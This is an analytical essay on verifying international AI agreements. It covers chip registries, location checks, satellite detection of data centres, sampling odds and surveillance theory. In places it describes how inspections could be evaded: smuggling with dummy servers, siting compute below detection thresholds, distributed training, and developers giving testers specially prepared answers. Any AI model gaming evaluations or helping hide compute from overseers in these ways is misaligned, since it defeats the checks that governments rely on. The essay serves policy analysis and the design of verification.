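# Who Monitors Whom in AI Verification and Surveillance Regimes

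## What AI verification is and what there is to observe

AI verification means checking whether those who build and run advanced artificial intelligence keep to rules they have accepted, such as those in a treaty between states or the conditions of a licence. The idea comes from arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites and international inspectors still visit nuclear plants. Researchers have been adapting it to AI since about 2023. They usually argue that a government will hesitate to restrain its own AI industry while it cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same. Any method of checking makes one party the observer and another the observed, and deciding who takes which role is as much a political matter as a technical one.

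### Verification, monitoring and surveillance

Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether a party keeps a rule it has accepted. This is close to the definition in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre. According to the handbook, the purposes of verification are to detect violations, deter them, and let parties that comply show that they do.

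Monitoring means only collecting observations. A seismometer that detects underground explosions is a monitoring device, and verification starts when someone uses its readings to judge whether a state has complied with a test ban. Monitoring can also happen where no rule exists, as when one state photographs another's building sites from orbit.

Surveillance is systematic observation that gives the observer influence over the observed, with or without consent. In *Surveillance*, the sociologist Lyon (2022) defines it as regular, methodical attention to details about people in order to influence, manage, protect or steer them. The definition is about people, but it extends fairly easily to companies and states. Surveillance need not be sinister, since its purpose can be protection. Lyon also observes that "monitoring" and "surveillance" can describe the same practice. People who say "surveillance"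 are usually thinking about power and resistance, while people who say "monitoring" want to know whether the method works.

A single signal from a computer chip can serve all three. A server at a known address sends a message to an AI chip, the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that identifies it, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip's owner can delay the reply. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend this kind of location verification for American export controls. They rate it highly effective and not invasive, though it offers little while a chip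 is in transit or in a warehouse.

If two states used the signal in a treaty, each would declare its chips, the two would agree on where the servers stand, and each would read the results for the other's chips. In terms the literature borrows from computer security, each state would be both a prover, which must show that it complies, and a verifier, which checks. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe this bargain as a rule of reciprocity, under which a party that wants to look deep into others' affairs must accept an equally deep look into its own.

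Under one state's export law, the same signal serves a different purpose. The results go to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, or to the exporter or an auditor working alongside it. This is still verification of a sort for the chip's buyer, who may have accepted conditions at the sale. It is closer to surveillance for the country where the chip now sits, which may have accepted nothing and has no servers that chips in America respond to. The US government writes the rule, judges the results and can penalise a foreign reseller. Strictly speaking, the treaty is surveillance too, because each state gains a hold over the other, but both states agreed to it.

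Avellar and Grunewald also describe the export check as verification, and they expect that methods tested in export enforcement could later be used to monitor international AI agreements. This is technically plausible, but a government that has been subject to such checks for years may be slow to accept them as neutral. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also concedes in its impact statement that someone could use verification mechanisms for harmful ends.

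### How a frontier model is made, and the traces it leaves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the level of today's most capable ones. Developers train it on specialised chips in a data centre, then evaluate and deploy it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what a verifier might want to establish: how many chips are in use, where they are and how much energy they draw, which data went into training, whether developers follow their declared safety procedures, and which industries use the finished system. The early, physical items are fairly easy to observe, but most of the rules that states might want concern the later, digital ones.

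Compute, the processing power that trains and runs a model, is the natural place to start because, unlike data and algorithms, people can count it but cannot copy it. Its production is also very concentrated. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a supply chain in which ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. The records of a handful of companies would therefore cover nearly every new AI chip. Chips are harder to trace once they leave the factory. NVIDIA, the leading designer, sells some directly, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors who supply scattered small resellers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7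 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to small known firms and unidentified owners.

Ownership records don't necessarily show where a chip is. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, because large facilities need heavy cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity. Below that size the method may fail. Epoch AI's catalogue accounts for only 15% of the chips, but Epoch searched only for large facilities, so a government with intelligence services should do better. Physical evidence can also be faked. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the allegations, the scheme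 used dummy servers with fake serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Outside observers can learn little about training. Thousands of chips work for months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but from the street a data centre doing this looks much like one answering customers' questions. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys possible tools. Security features in the chips could log traces of what they run. Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange. Power meters and similar sensors could estimate the total computation, which a verifier would compare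 with the total the developer declared. Staff might also expose a violation by blowing the whistle, contradicting each other in interviews or talking to a foreign intelligence service. These human sources are closest to ready, but their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Much of the hardware has yet to be built or tested against a serious attack.

Evaluation means testing the model, for instance for whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. It produces a set of scores and a report. These help a verifier only if the tested model is the one in use and there is no stronger, untested model elsewhere. Examining the model's weights cannot yet replace testing, since the Scientific Advisory Board judged current techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings inadequate for proving its properties to other parties.

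When a model is deployed as a public product, anyone can observe it by asking it questions. Baker and colleagues explain why this isn't enough. A secret deployment, say for cyberattacks or disinformation, never appears in public. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers and give them specially prepared answers, and testers can learn little about how a model was trained even from honest answers. The size of a project also affects how much there is to observe. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues put the cost of creating the largest models at hundreds of millions of dollars at the time of writing, while someone who has an open model's weights can alter it and run it on a small scale on consumer hardware for thousands. They also say that a commitment can be verified only if compliance or non-compliance leaves evidence that another party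 could in theory find. Promises about beliefs and intentions don't leave such evidence, though they can still help to build norms.

Baker and colleagues divide a verifier's work into two jobs. The first is to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the prover says they are and obey the rule. The second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The search for hidden capacity seems to be the weaker part. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that it is the first part of a control regime to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, because small facilities are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

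Nuclear inspectors have the same two jobs but better physical evidence to work with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach as a combination of material accounting, on-site inspection, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. Most of these have a rough equivalent for AI, but environmental sampling has no obvious one. A swab can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, while a chip keeps no trace of the model it trained once its memory is cleared.

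### The parties

Eight kinds of party have a stake in any verification arrangement, and what each can observe depends largely on its position in the chain from chip to user.

| Party | What its position lets it observe | What others may want to observe of it |
|---|---|---|
| States with frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China | Domestic developers, through national law; rivals, through satellites and intelligence | Training runs and deployments by companies, armed forces and intelligence services |
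| States that host data centres | Sites, power supply and imports on their own territory | Whether chips stay where the exporter allowed them, and who rents them |
| States with neither | Public information, and whatever a treaty organisation shares | Little, apart from chips in transit or on resale |
| Developers | Their own models, data, code and test results, and their users' requests | Nearly all of the above |
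| Chip designers and manufacturers | Production volumes, first buyers, possibly the location of chips | Output, sales and any hidden functions in the hardware |
| Cloud providers | Which customer rents how much compute | Customer lists and spare capacity |
| Inspectors | Whatever access the rules and the host allow | Their independence, and what they carry away with them |
| The public | Products, published reports and leaks | Personal data that passes through the systems under inspection |

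Several of these parties have different roles in different arrangements. The Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model, and the cloud provider would check for that notification before providing the compute. The cloud provider would then be inspecting its own customers. Export controls already push chip sellers partly toward this role.

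States with neither AI developers nor large data centres are in the weakest position. They gain little from reciprocal access because they have nothing to open to others in return, although a dangerous model could harm them as much as anyone. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) thought cooperative verification especially useful for states that lack the means to check for themselves.

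### The position in December 2026

No AI treaty with inspections is in force. The US and China have agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They have also agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that will work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concluded in late November that verification arrangements acceptable to both countries still need research and testing. Some monitoring already happens without such arrangements. China, the European Union and California have binding rules on AI, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes; American export controls apply to chips abroad; and outside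 evaluators test some developers' models by invitation. So most monitoring today consists of governments watching companies in their own jurisdiction or foreign buyers, and hardly any of it is the mutual monitoring familiar from arms control.

### Five questions about any arrangement

Technical descriptions of AI verification schemes tend to focus on whether a method works. To find out who is watching whom, a reader has to ask who sees, who is seen, who sets the standard, who can dispute a finding, and who can leave the scheme.

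People other than the inspectors often see what verification reveals. An exporter that times its chips' replies also learns where its customers keep them, and Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could leak sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever holds it. Satellites can also observe states that never joined a treaty, although, as UNIDIR and VERTIC point out, the treaty organisation has no legal power to verify them.

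Setting the standard includes both writing the rule and choosing a measurement to stand in for it, such as a ceiling on the number of operations in a training run. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could confirm compliance with such a ceiling without knowing whether the ceiling addresses the danger that prompted it. Whoever picks the number has much influence over what everyone else must reveal.

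Disputes will arise because the evidence is seldom conclusive. A chip that stops replying could be on its way to a smuggler or just broken. Recourse is the observed party's power to contest a finding and have it reviewed. The UN's experts held that even when an international body does the checking, the states in the agreement remain finally responsible for judging compliance, so a member state has at least some say in the judgment. A company accused under a foreign export law, however, has to argue its case before the authorities of the state that accused it.

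Leaving is easiest for a state that belongs to a treaty, since most treaties allow withdrawal, though withdrawing raises some suspicion. A data centre that depends on American chips can leave the export regime only by giving up new chips, and the law still applies to the chips it already has. Its government cannot withdraw on its behalf because the government never joined the regime.

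## What being watched does: theories of observation applied to states

A data centre that depends on American chips and cannot leave the export regime is in a position that social theorists have studied mostly in prisons, schools and factories. These theorists disagree about what observation does to people, so they predict different effects of inspection on a state or a company. Several international relations scholars have applied these ideas to states, usually to argue that monitoring is a form of power. Others think states let inspectors in simply because they want to know what their rivals are doing.

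### Bentham's prison and its open doors

In 1787 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote *Panopticon*, a series of letters about a type of building his brother had designed. It describes a circular prison with cells around the edge and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and an iron grating facing the lodge, so the inspector can see the prisoner's every movement by daylight. Blinds hide the inspector, and partitions inside the lodge stop stray light from revealing whether anyone is there. Walls between the cells keep the prisoners from seeing each other. A building 100 feet across with four storeys of cells would hold 192 people, and Bentham thought one inspector could watch them all.

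Ideally the inspector would watch everyone all the time. Since that is impossible, Bentham wanted each prisoner to believe at every moment that someone might be watching, and to be unable to find out otherwise. He did not think this belief would last without real inspection behind it, a point that summaries of the Panopticon often leave out. Prisoners would try a small offence, then a larger one, and learn from the results whether the inspection was loose or strict.

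An inspection regime deters cheating only if the chance of detection is high enough. Suppose a party gains *g* from a violation if it goes undetected and loses *c* if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pc*, which means when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *c*). If the penalty is four times the gain, any chance of detection above one in five will deter. If the gain is nine times the penalty, as it might be for a decisive lead in AI, the chance has to exceed 90%. Deterrence depends on the inspected party's own estimate of *p*, which it can improve by experiment. A developer could test how closely inspectors read its declarations by leaving out one small training run. Random checks can therefore replace constant watching, but they have to be frequent enough to catch these early experiments.

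Bentham also asked who would guard the guards. The head keeper would see the junior staff as clearly as the prisoners. A visiting magistrate would see everything at once, whereas in an ordinary prison of 900 cells he could look into only one at a time while the keepers tidied up the rest. Above all, Bentham wanted the doors open to the public at large, which he called "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". Whether visitors came out of concern for a relative or out of curiosity, their presence would make them witnesses and judges if the inspector abused the position. Bentham saw no honest reason to object to this where it was practicable.

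AI developers and governments do have an honest reason to limit visitors, who could carry off secrets unrelated to compliance. Under Bentham's plan, each extra check on the inspector also exposes the prisoners further, because the public checks on him by watching the prisoners from the lodge. A treaty body could partly avoid this by publishing its methods, budget and staffing while keeping what its inspectors saw confidential, but outsiders would then have to take its findings on trust. Bentham never got to test his open doors. He spent much of the 1790s trying to build the prison, and got as far as contracts and sites before the government turned it down.

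### Foucault on the examination and the norm

Foucault's *Discipline & Punish* (1995; first published in French in 1975) turned Bentham's prison into a general model of power. Foucault starts from unequal visibility. The inspector sees everything and stays out of sight, while the prisoner "is seen, but he does not see". Because the prisoner can never check whether the tower is occupied, it hardly matters who is in it, or whether anyone is. Eventually prisoners start to apply the rules to themselves.

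Discipline, in Foucault's sense, goes further than deterrence. A deterred prisoner makes the calculation above and would offend if the tower were certainly empty, but a disciplined prisoner no longer makes it. If a company or ministry complied because it was deterred, violations should return fairly quickly once inspectors leave. If it was disciplined, it should carry on much as before, because its staff have come to regard the rule as part of doing the job properly.

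Foucault's earlier chapter, *The means of correct training* (1977), is more useful for thinking about AI than his chapter on the Panopticon. It describes three techniques that spread through armies, schools and hospitals in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Hierarchical observation arranges people so that supervisors can see them. Normalising judgement compares them with a standard and with each other. The examination combines the two and produces a file. At the École Militaire in Paris, officers sorted pupils into classes and marked each class with its own epaulette, from silver for the very good down to brown wool for the bad. Pupils could move up or down as new reports came in.

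Foucault contrasts this kind of norm with a law. A law divides acts into permitted and forbidden, and someone who has not broken it can forget about it. A norm places people on a scale, where nearly everyone could rank higher. A ceiling on the size of training runs works like a law, while a safety score works like a norm. A verification scheme that began with the ceiling could drift toward scores, since inspectors would already be collecting records that somebody would want to compare. The observed parties would then have to keep improving on a test someone else designed, which is a much larger obligation than the one they accepted. The records would also outlast the inspection, and a later government could use them for purposes the original parties never discussed.

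Foucault's evidence consists largely of regulations, plans and manuals, which are better evidence of what the people in charge wanted than of how pupils and prisoners behaved. Boyne (2000) lists the failure to produce reliably docile people among the standard objections to the model, but would keep the Panopticon as an ideal type, a simplified case to compare real ones with. Yar (2003), in *Panoptic Power and the Pathologisation of Vision*, finds that writers on surveillance tend to adopt the model wholesale, reject it wholesale or accept it with qualifications. For states, accepting it with qualifications seems the most sensible. Foucault's account is also less one-sided than the image of the central tower suggests. The chapter on training in *Discipline & Punish* describes surveillance that runs mostly downwards but partly upwards and sideways, with supervisors themselves supervised, and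 the book reports that Bentham's design opened the prison to public inspection as well as using blinds to hide the inspector from the prisoners.

### When the many watch the few

The Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen thought Foucault had explained how the few came to watch the many but missed how the many also came to watch the few. In *The Viewer Society*, Mathiesen (1997) points out that the mass press grew up in the same decades as the modern prison, and that film, radio and television followed, with hundreds of millions of people learning to watch the few. He calls this the synopticon.

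In Mathiesen's synopticon, the many watch the few, but the few who appear on the screen, or their employers, largely decide what the many see. He therefore doesn't consider it a remedy that lets the public monitor those who monitor it. In 1991 Norway's commercial banks, insurers and their associations together employed more than 70 information professionals, and the industrial company Norsk Hydro had about 60, more than the editorial staff of the Labour Party's main newspaper. Constant coverage of personalities and crime also shapes how viewers understand the world. Doyle (2011), in *Revisiting the synopticon*, objects that this picture of the media is too top-down and leaves out resistance, alternative media and the internet. The objection is fair, but Mathiesen's warning applies quite well to published safety reports and televised summits, where millions of people can watch the leaders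 of an AI company or a government closely and still see only what those leaders have chosen to release.

Mathiesen also has some evidence on how surveillance affects behaviour, and it supports only part of Foucault's account. An official inquiry in 1996 confirmed that the Norwegian secret police had illegally watched communists and other left-wing groups for decades, and had registered children as young as eleven. The people under surveillance became cautious and secretive, and some used cover names for their children at political summer camps, but they did not change their politics. Mathiesen saw much the same in Wisconsin in the 1950s, during Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against suspected communists. If governments and companies react like this, heavy monitoring will make violations more secretive without changing what the parties want. But the Norwegian surveillance was covert and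 nobody had consented to it, so the comparison fits spying on AI laboratories better than it fits inspections that a state has negotiated and can prepare for.

### Making things countable and auditable

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott argues that before governments can watch a society, they have to make it legible, meaning simple and uniform enough for an official to read from a distance. They impose permanent surnames, standard weights and maps of who owns which field. Scott's best-known example is German forestry. Officials wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, and mixed woodland was hard to count, so foresters replaced it with even rows of a single species. The first crop did very well, but later ones suffered because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil healthy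 but weren't recorded in the accounts.

If Scott's argument holds for AI, a verification regime would change the industry as well as observe it. Inspectors could most easily check a few large, registered data centres full of standard chips, so rules would tend to favour such sites. Some useful research might disappear because it didn't fit the reporting forms. Parties with something to hide would choose arrangements that are hard to inspect. For example, satellites may miss data centres smaller than 10 megawatts, so anyone who knows that figure can build below it.

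The accounting scholar Michael Power made a similar argument about organisations in *The Audit Society* (1997), after a great expansion of auditing in Britain. Auditors rarely have the time or expertise to check the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations respond by making themselves auditable, which Power says tends to go wrong in one of two ways. In decoupling, a compliance office produces tidy records that have little to do with what other staff do. In colonisation, the demands of the audit spread through the organisation until staff spend their effort on whatever leaves a good audit trail.

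Both outcomes are plausible for AI developers. An inspector could confirm that a company had followed all its declared safety procedures and still learn little about whether the model was dangerous. But some reshaping is necessary for verification. A data centre whose owner has laid out the cabling so that inspectors can fit network taps is auditable in Power's sense, and this makes it more trustworthy. Reshaping helps when the record comes from the activity the rule covers, rather than from paperwork describing it. On this reasoning, a power meter is better evidence than a policy document, though owners can try to manipulate both.

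### States that are graded, and by whom

In *Examining the State* (2008), Löwenheim applied Foucault's concept of examination directly to countries. He argues that governance indicators, which rate states on such things as corruption and the quality of administration, reproduce hierarchy among states. Powerful states examine themselves, examine poorer ones or adopt the results of someone else's examination, and poorer states cannot simply ignore their ratings. The ratings also treat each state as responsible for its own condition, which draws attention away from what powerful states and international organisations contributed to it. In *The globalized state*, Buduru and Pal describe the same rapid growth in indicators from the World Bank, campaigning groups and private risk assessors. They also see a growth in monitoring, but interpret it more mildly, as a loose way of coordinating states.

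Löwenheim's argument is mainly interpretive. *Politics by Number*, a 2015 article by Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, provides better evidence that grading changes what states do. It studies the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once they appeared in the report. This happened without inspections or a treaty with the United States, and Kelley and Simmons interpret it as a response to social pressure. But a criminal law is easier to pass than to enforce, so the finding is better evidence of an effect on legislation than of an effect on trafficking.

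The pressure was also financial, because American law allows the government to withhold some foreign aid from countries in the lowest tier. The State Department did not rank the United States until 2010. Joseph, another scholar who draws on Foucault, writes that dominance through techniques of governance comes "protected by the armour of coercion". Ratings of national AI safety would probably work the same way, since a low mark from a country that controls the supply of chips would be much harder to ignore than the same mark from a university.

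Other scholars have applied Foucault's later idea of governmentality, which roughly means governing people by shaping how they conduct themselves. They argue that in the 1980s and 1990s arms control changed from a set of bargains between sovereign governments about their arsenals into a form of regulation that reached deep into domestic life. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, visit ordinary commercial chemical plants. On this view, governments also learned from arms control to treat one way of managing weapons as the only reasonable way. AI agreements would reach further into domestic life from the start, because private companies own most of the equipment that inspectors would want to see.

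The argument also applies to independent monitors. *Governance to governmentality* uses the campaign to ban landmines as a case of campaigning groups taking on work that looked like government. It maintains that states came to act through these groups as well as on them, and did not lose power to them. An outside evaluator that tests models for a government, and can do so only while the developer grants access, is in a similar position.

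Hasib and Eko (2026), in *Between Duty and Discipline*, apply the argument to AI policy. They find that the European Union's AI Act and the UN report *Governing AI for Humanity* both use the language of dignity and autonomy but rely on surveillance, classification and statistical risk assessment for implementation. They conclude that people affected by the rules need a real part in making them. Their evidence is the wording of the documents, so it cannot show whether people end up less free. Any regulator also has to classify something, and a category that triggers extra checks on a company may protect its customers.

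In the 1999 article *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson asks why so many people in the West find nuclear weapons alarming only in certain hands. The usual arguments for keeping the weapons from poorer countries are that these countries supposedly cannot afford them, would not be stable enough for deterrence to work, lack the technical skill to keep them safe, or have governments too immature to trust. Gusterson answers that each charge could also be made against the established nuclear powers, including the United States, which has had serious accidents with its own weapons. The law has a similar double standard, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty puts most of its inspections on states without the bomb. Gusterson's argument does not prove that all owners are equally safe, but it gives anyone designing an AI regime a practical test,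 which is to apply the criteria for "responsible" developers to their own side first.

### Why states might want to be watched

Many international relations scholars would find this too gloomy. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that self-interested states create international institutions partly to get reliable information, without which they would miss bargains that benefit everyone. On this account, verification helps the parties to an agreement by giving them that information.

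Suppose two states would both rather restrain their AI programmes together than race. Each values joint restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and being the only one to hold back at 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* to it and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is the better choice only when *q* is above one half. Two states that put *q* at 40% will race, although both would prefer joint restraint. Inspections that raise each state's estimate to 80% make both better off without either dominating the other.

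In this situation a state that complies wants the other side to see that it is complying, which is probably not true of Bentham's prisoners. The argument therefore explains why two rivals of similar strength would volunteer to be inspected, which the Panopticon cannot. But if racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, each state would be tempted to cheat however much it trusted the other, and inspections would help only if they exposed cheating early enough for the other side to respond. States may also refuse inspections that would show a rival too much about their forces.

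The historical record suggests that states volunteer to be watched for several reasons at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes agreements that seek disarmament, stability or advantage over the other side, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued more than one of these together. Its main example is the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for strategic stability cannot by itself explain the Cold War talks. Washington and Moscow also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics, because they feared these challenges could bring them into conflict.

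If Cameron is right, the cooperative and critical accounts can both be true of the same agreement. Verification was a bargain between equals for the two superpowers, but it also helped them stay more powerful than every other state. An AI agreement between the United States and China could easily have both features, and a government in Brasília or Jakarta would have reason to judge it differently from one in Washington.

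### How far a state resembles a prisoner

A state in a reciprocal treaty has more control over its inspection than a prisoner in Bentham's panopticon, to whom some recent writing on AI governance compares inspected states. The state has agreed to the treaty's terms, inspects the other side in return and can normally withdraw, whereas the prisoner never agreed to be watched, cannot see the inspector and cannot leave. Foucault also stresses that the prisoners are cut off from each other, while states hold conferences, share intelligence and form blocs against an inspector they distrust.

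Self-discipline must mean something different for a state than for a person, because a state has no single conscience. Lawyers in a foreign ministry may come to treat a treaty as binding while a military programme continues in secret. Inspection probably strengthens the officials who already favour compliance, because they can tell their colleagues that someone will check.

How well the comparison fits depends on who is being watched. The table lists the main cases, including Iraq after its defeat in 1991, when the UN Security Council imposed weapons inspections as a condition of the ceasefire.

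| Observed party | Did it consent? | Can it watch back? | Can it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States or China in a reciprocal AI treaty | Yes | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, at a diplomatic cost |
| A treaty member with no AI industry | Yes, probably with little say over the terms | Only through a treaty body | Yes, but it loses what the treaty body shares |
| A state hosting American chips under export law | Often no | No | Only by doing without new chips |
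| A frontier developer under its own country's law | Only through the political process | Partly, through courts and lobbying | Only by moving or closing |
| Iraq after 1991 | Under threat of force | No | No |
| An engineer or user whose data inspectors collect | Rarely | Rarely | By giving up the job or the service |

Among arrangements that already exist for AI, the one in the third row is closest to the prison. The buyers of the chips accepted the conditions when they bought them, but a country that wants to train large models has few alternatives, although it would have more if Chinese chips continue to improve. Elmer (2003) similarly argues that describing consumers as freely trading personal information for rewards plays down how often the collection is automatic or people have no realistic way to decline.

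Developers are harder to classify. They depend on governments for licences and contracts, but they have money, expertise and lawyers. According to Hasib and Eko, when the American developer Anthropic asked the US Department of War to rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and cancelled contracts worth millions. Anthropic sued, and a federal court in California granted an injunction. An inmate of the Panopticon could not have mounted such a challenge, and a small reseller in a third country could not easily do so if accused under American export law.

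The people in the last row are the easiest to overlook because negotiators talk about states. A government that signs a treaty consents on behalf of everyone inside its borders. An engineer whose messages inspectors read, or a cloud customer whose traffic passes through a network tap, has not individually agreed to this and may never learn what was collected about them. The right to withdraw from the treaty belongs to the government and doesn't protect these people.

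## Choosing what is watched

Whether an engineer's messages end up in an inspector's files depends largely on what the inspectors choose to watch. They can count chips, look for data centres, check training runs, test finished models or talk to the people who do the work. The choice also determines whose permission they need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the permission they require. A government can study satellite images, customs records and bank transfers without asking the state it suspects. Inspectors can enter a data centre, chip factory or laboratory only if the host state lets them in. Chips that report their own location or use require the manufacturers' cooperation, and millions of chips without such features are already in circulation.

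### Chips

Counting chips is the simplest check. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that owners register every AI chip and its location with a central regulator, and update the register whenever they sell one. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips. Serial numbers are easy to fake, so each chip would ideally hold a secret cryptographic key that identifies it.

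A count can be out of date as soon as the inspectors leave, so Scher and Thiergart add two kinds of continuous monitoring. Cameras pointed at the racks would show anyone removing, swapping or altering a chip. At monitored entrances, the host and the inspectors would jointly watch everything that goes in or out, an idea taken from the START nuclear treaty. They estimate that inspectors could set up cameras immediately, and that chip counts could be in place within a year and monitored entrances within two.

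Scher and Thiergart describe these as quick, low-confidence estimates, and they assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. MIRI, the institute where they did this work, still describes inspections as possible almost immediately in its 2026 article *Summary*. The institute favours an international agreement to halt or limit AI development, so it has some stake in verification looking feasible. But there is little doubt that inspectors could count and film equipment, and the main obstacle is getting access to it.

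Inspectors would mostly observe data centre operators and their staff, who would work on camera. Customers are less exposed because neither counting chips nor filming them reveals what the chips are computing, which is also the method's main weakness. However, an inspector can see that switched-off chips are idle if the owner has taken them out of the racks and stacked them on a table. A treaty body or a rival state could count the chips if the host agrees.

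### What a random check can find

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 1% of the registered chips are missing or misused, and inspectors pick 300 at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of being in order, so the chance that all 300 are in order is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip.

If inspectors pick 300 chips to check, they have about the same chance of noticing that 1% are missing from a fleet of a million as from a fleet of ten thousand. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, enough for a serious secret project. To have the same chance of noticing 1,000 missing chips in a million, inspectors would need about 3,000 picks.

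The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the chips, and that the host cannot predict the choice or move chips to fill the gaps. It also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine, which is reasonable for missing chips but optimistic for misused ones. If they recognised misuse only half the time, the probability would fall to 78%.

Finally, the sample has to be drawn from the whole fleet. Because inspectors have to travel to each data centre, they would be tempted to visit only ten out of a hundred and check 30 chips at each. If the data centres were all the same size and the owner had emptied one, 1% of the chips would be missing, but the inspectors would have only a 10% chance of visiting the emptied data centre.

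Sampling registered chips cannot detect violations at an undeclared site. Suppose a state registers 100,000 chips, all present and properly used, and runs another 10,000 at a secret site. One in eleven of its chips is then in violation, but inspectors could examine every registered chip without finding a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheat takes the route least likely to be detected. If the search for hidden sites succeeds only 20% of the time, the whole regime has roughly a 20% chance of detecting a violation, however good the sampling is.

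Inspectors can partly fix this by drawing the sample from the factory's records instead of the host's declaration. A chip at a hidden site then counts as missing, because the host cannot show it to them. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. This should work well for new chips, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, but it works less well for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave around a million existing chips unaccounted for.

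### Data centres

The alternative is to look for the buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips needs tall cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt limit for reliable detection by satellite is based on a single test of image-classifying software. The software missed all four of the smaller data centres, though four is a very small sample.

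These results apply to owners who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Electricity records don't settle whether such sites exist, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load day and night.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on the discovery of secret data centres. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites, so 20 sites of 5,000 chips might do the work of one site with 100,000. Each would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. More efficient algorithms also make secret sites harder to find, because they reduce the number of chips needed. At the rate of improvement Scher and Thiergart cite,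 a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed about 1,000 two years later. The data centre required would have shrunk from one that analysts can identify in satellite images to one that looks like a supermarket.

Unlike satellites, aircraft need access to the airspace, and getting electricity records usually requires the utility's help. A wide search also covers many people who have nothing to do with AI. To find 100 chips through electricity records, investigators would have to sort through millions of ordinary commercial customers.

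Searches can still be useful when they force a violator to take other risks. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a data centre under water. The state might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building underwater data centres, and that company's employees would then know about it.

### Training runs

Inspectors need closer access to learn what chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, three that rely on equipment and three that rely on people. They call these approaches layers because each could in principle check both declared and undeclared uses of compute, and so back up the others.

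Security features inside the chips would give the most direct evidence. A chip can be built to start only with approved system software, which could then sign a record of the code and data that went into each model. It could also refuse to run without a licence, which would make a hidden cluster useless. But inspectors would be relying on the suspect's own hardware. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that Intel reported for 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

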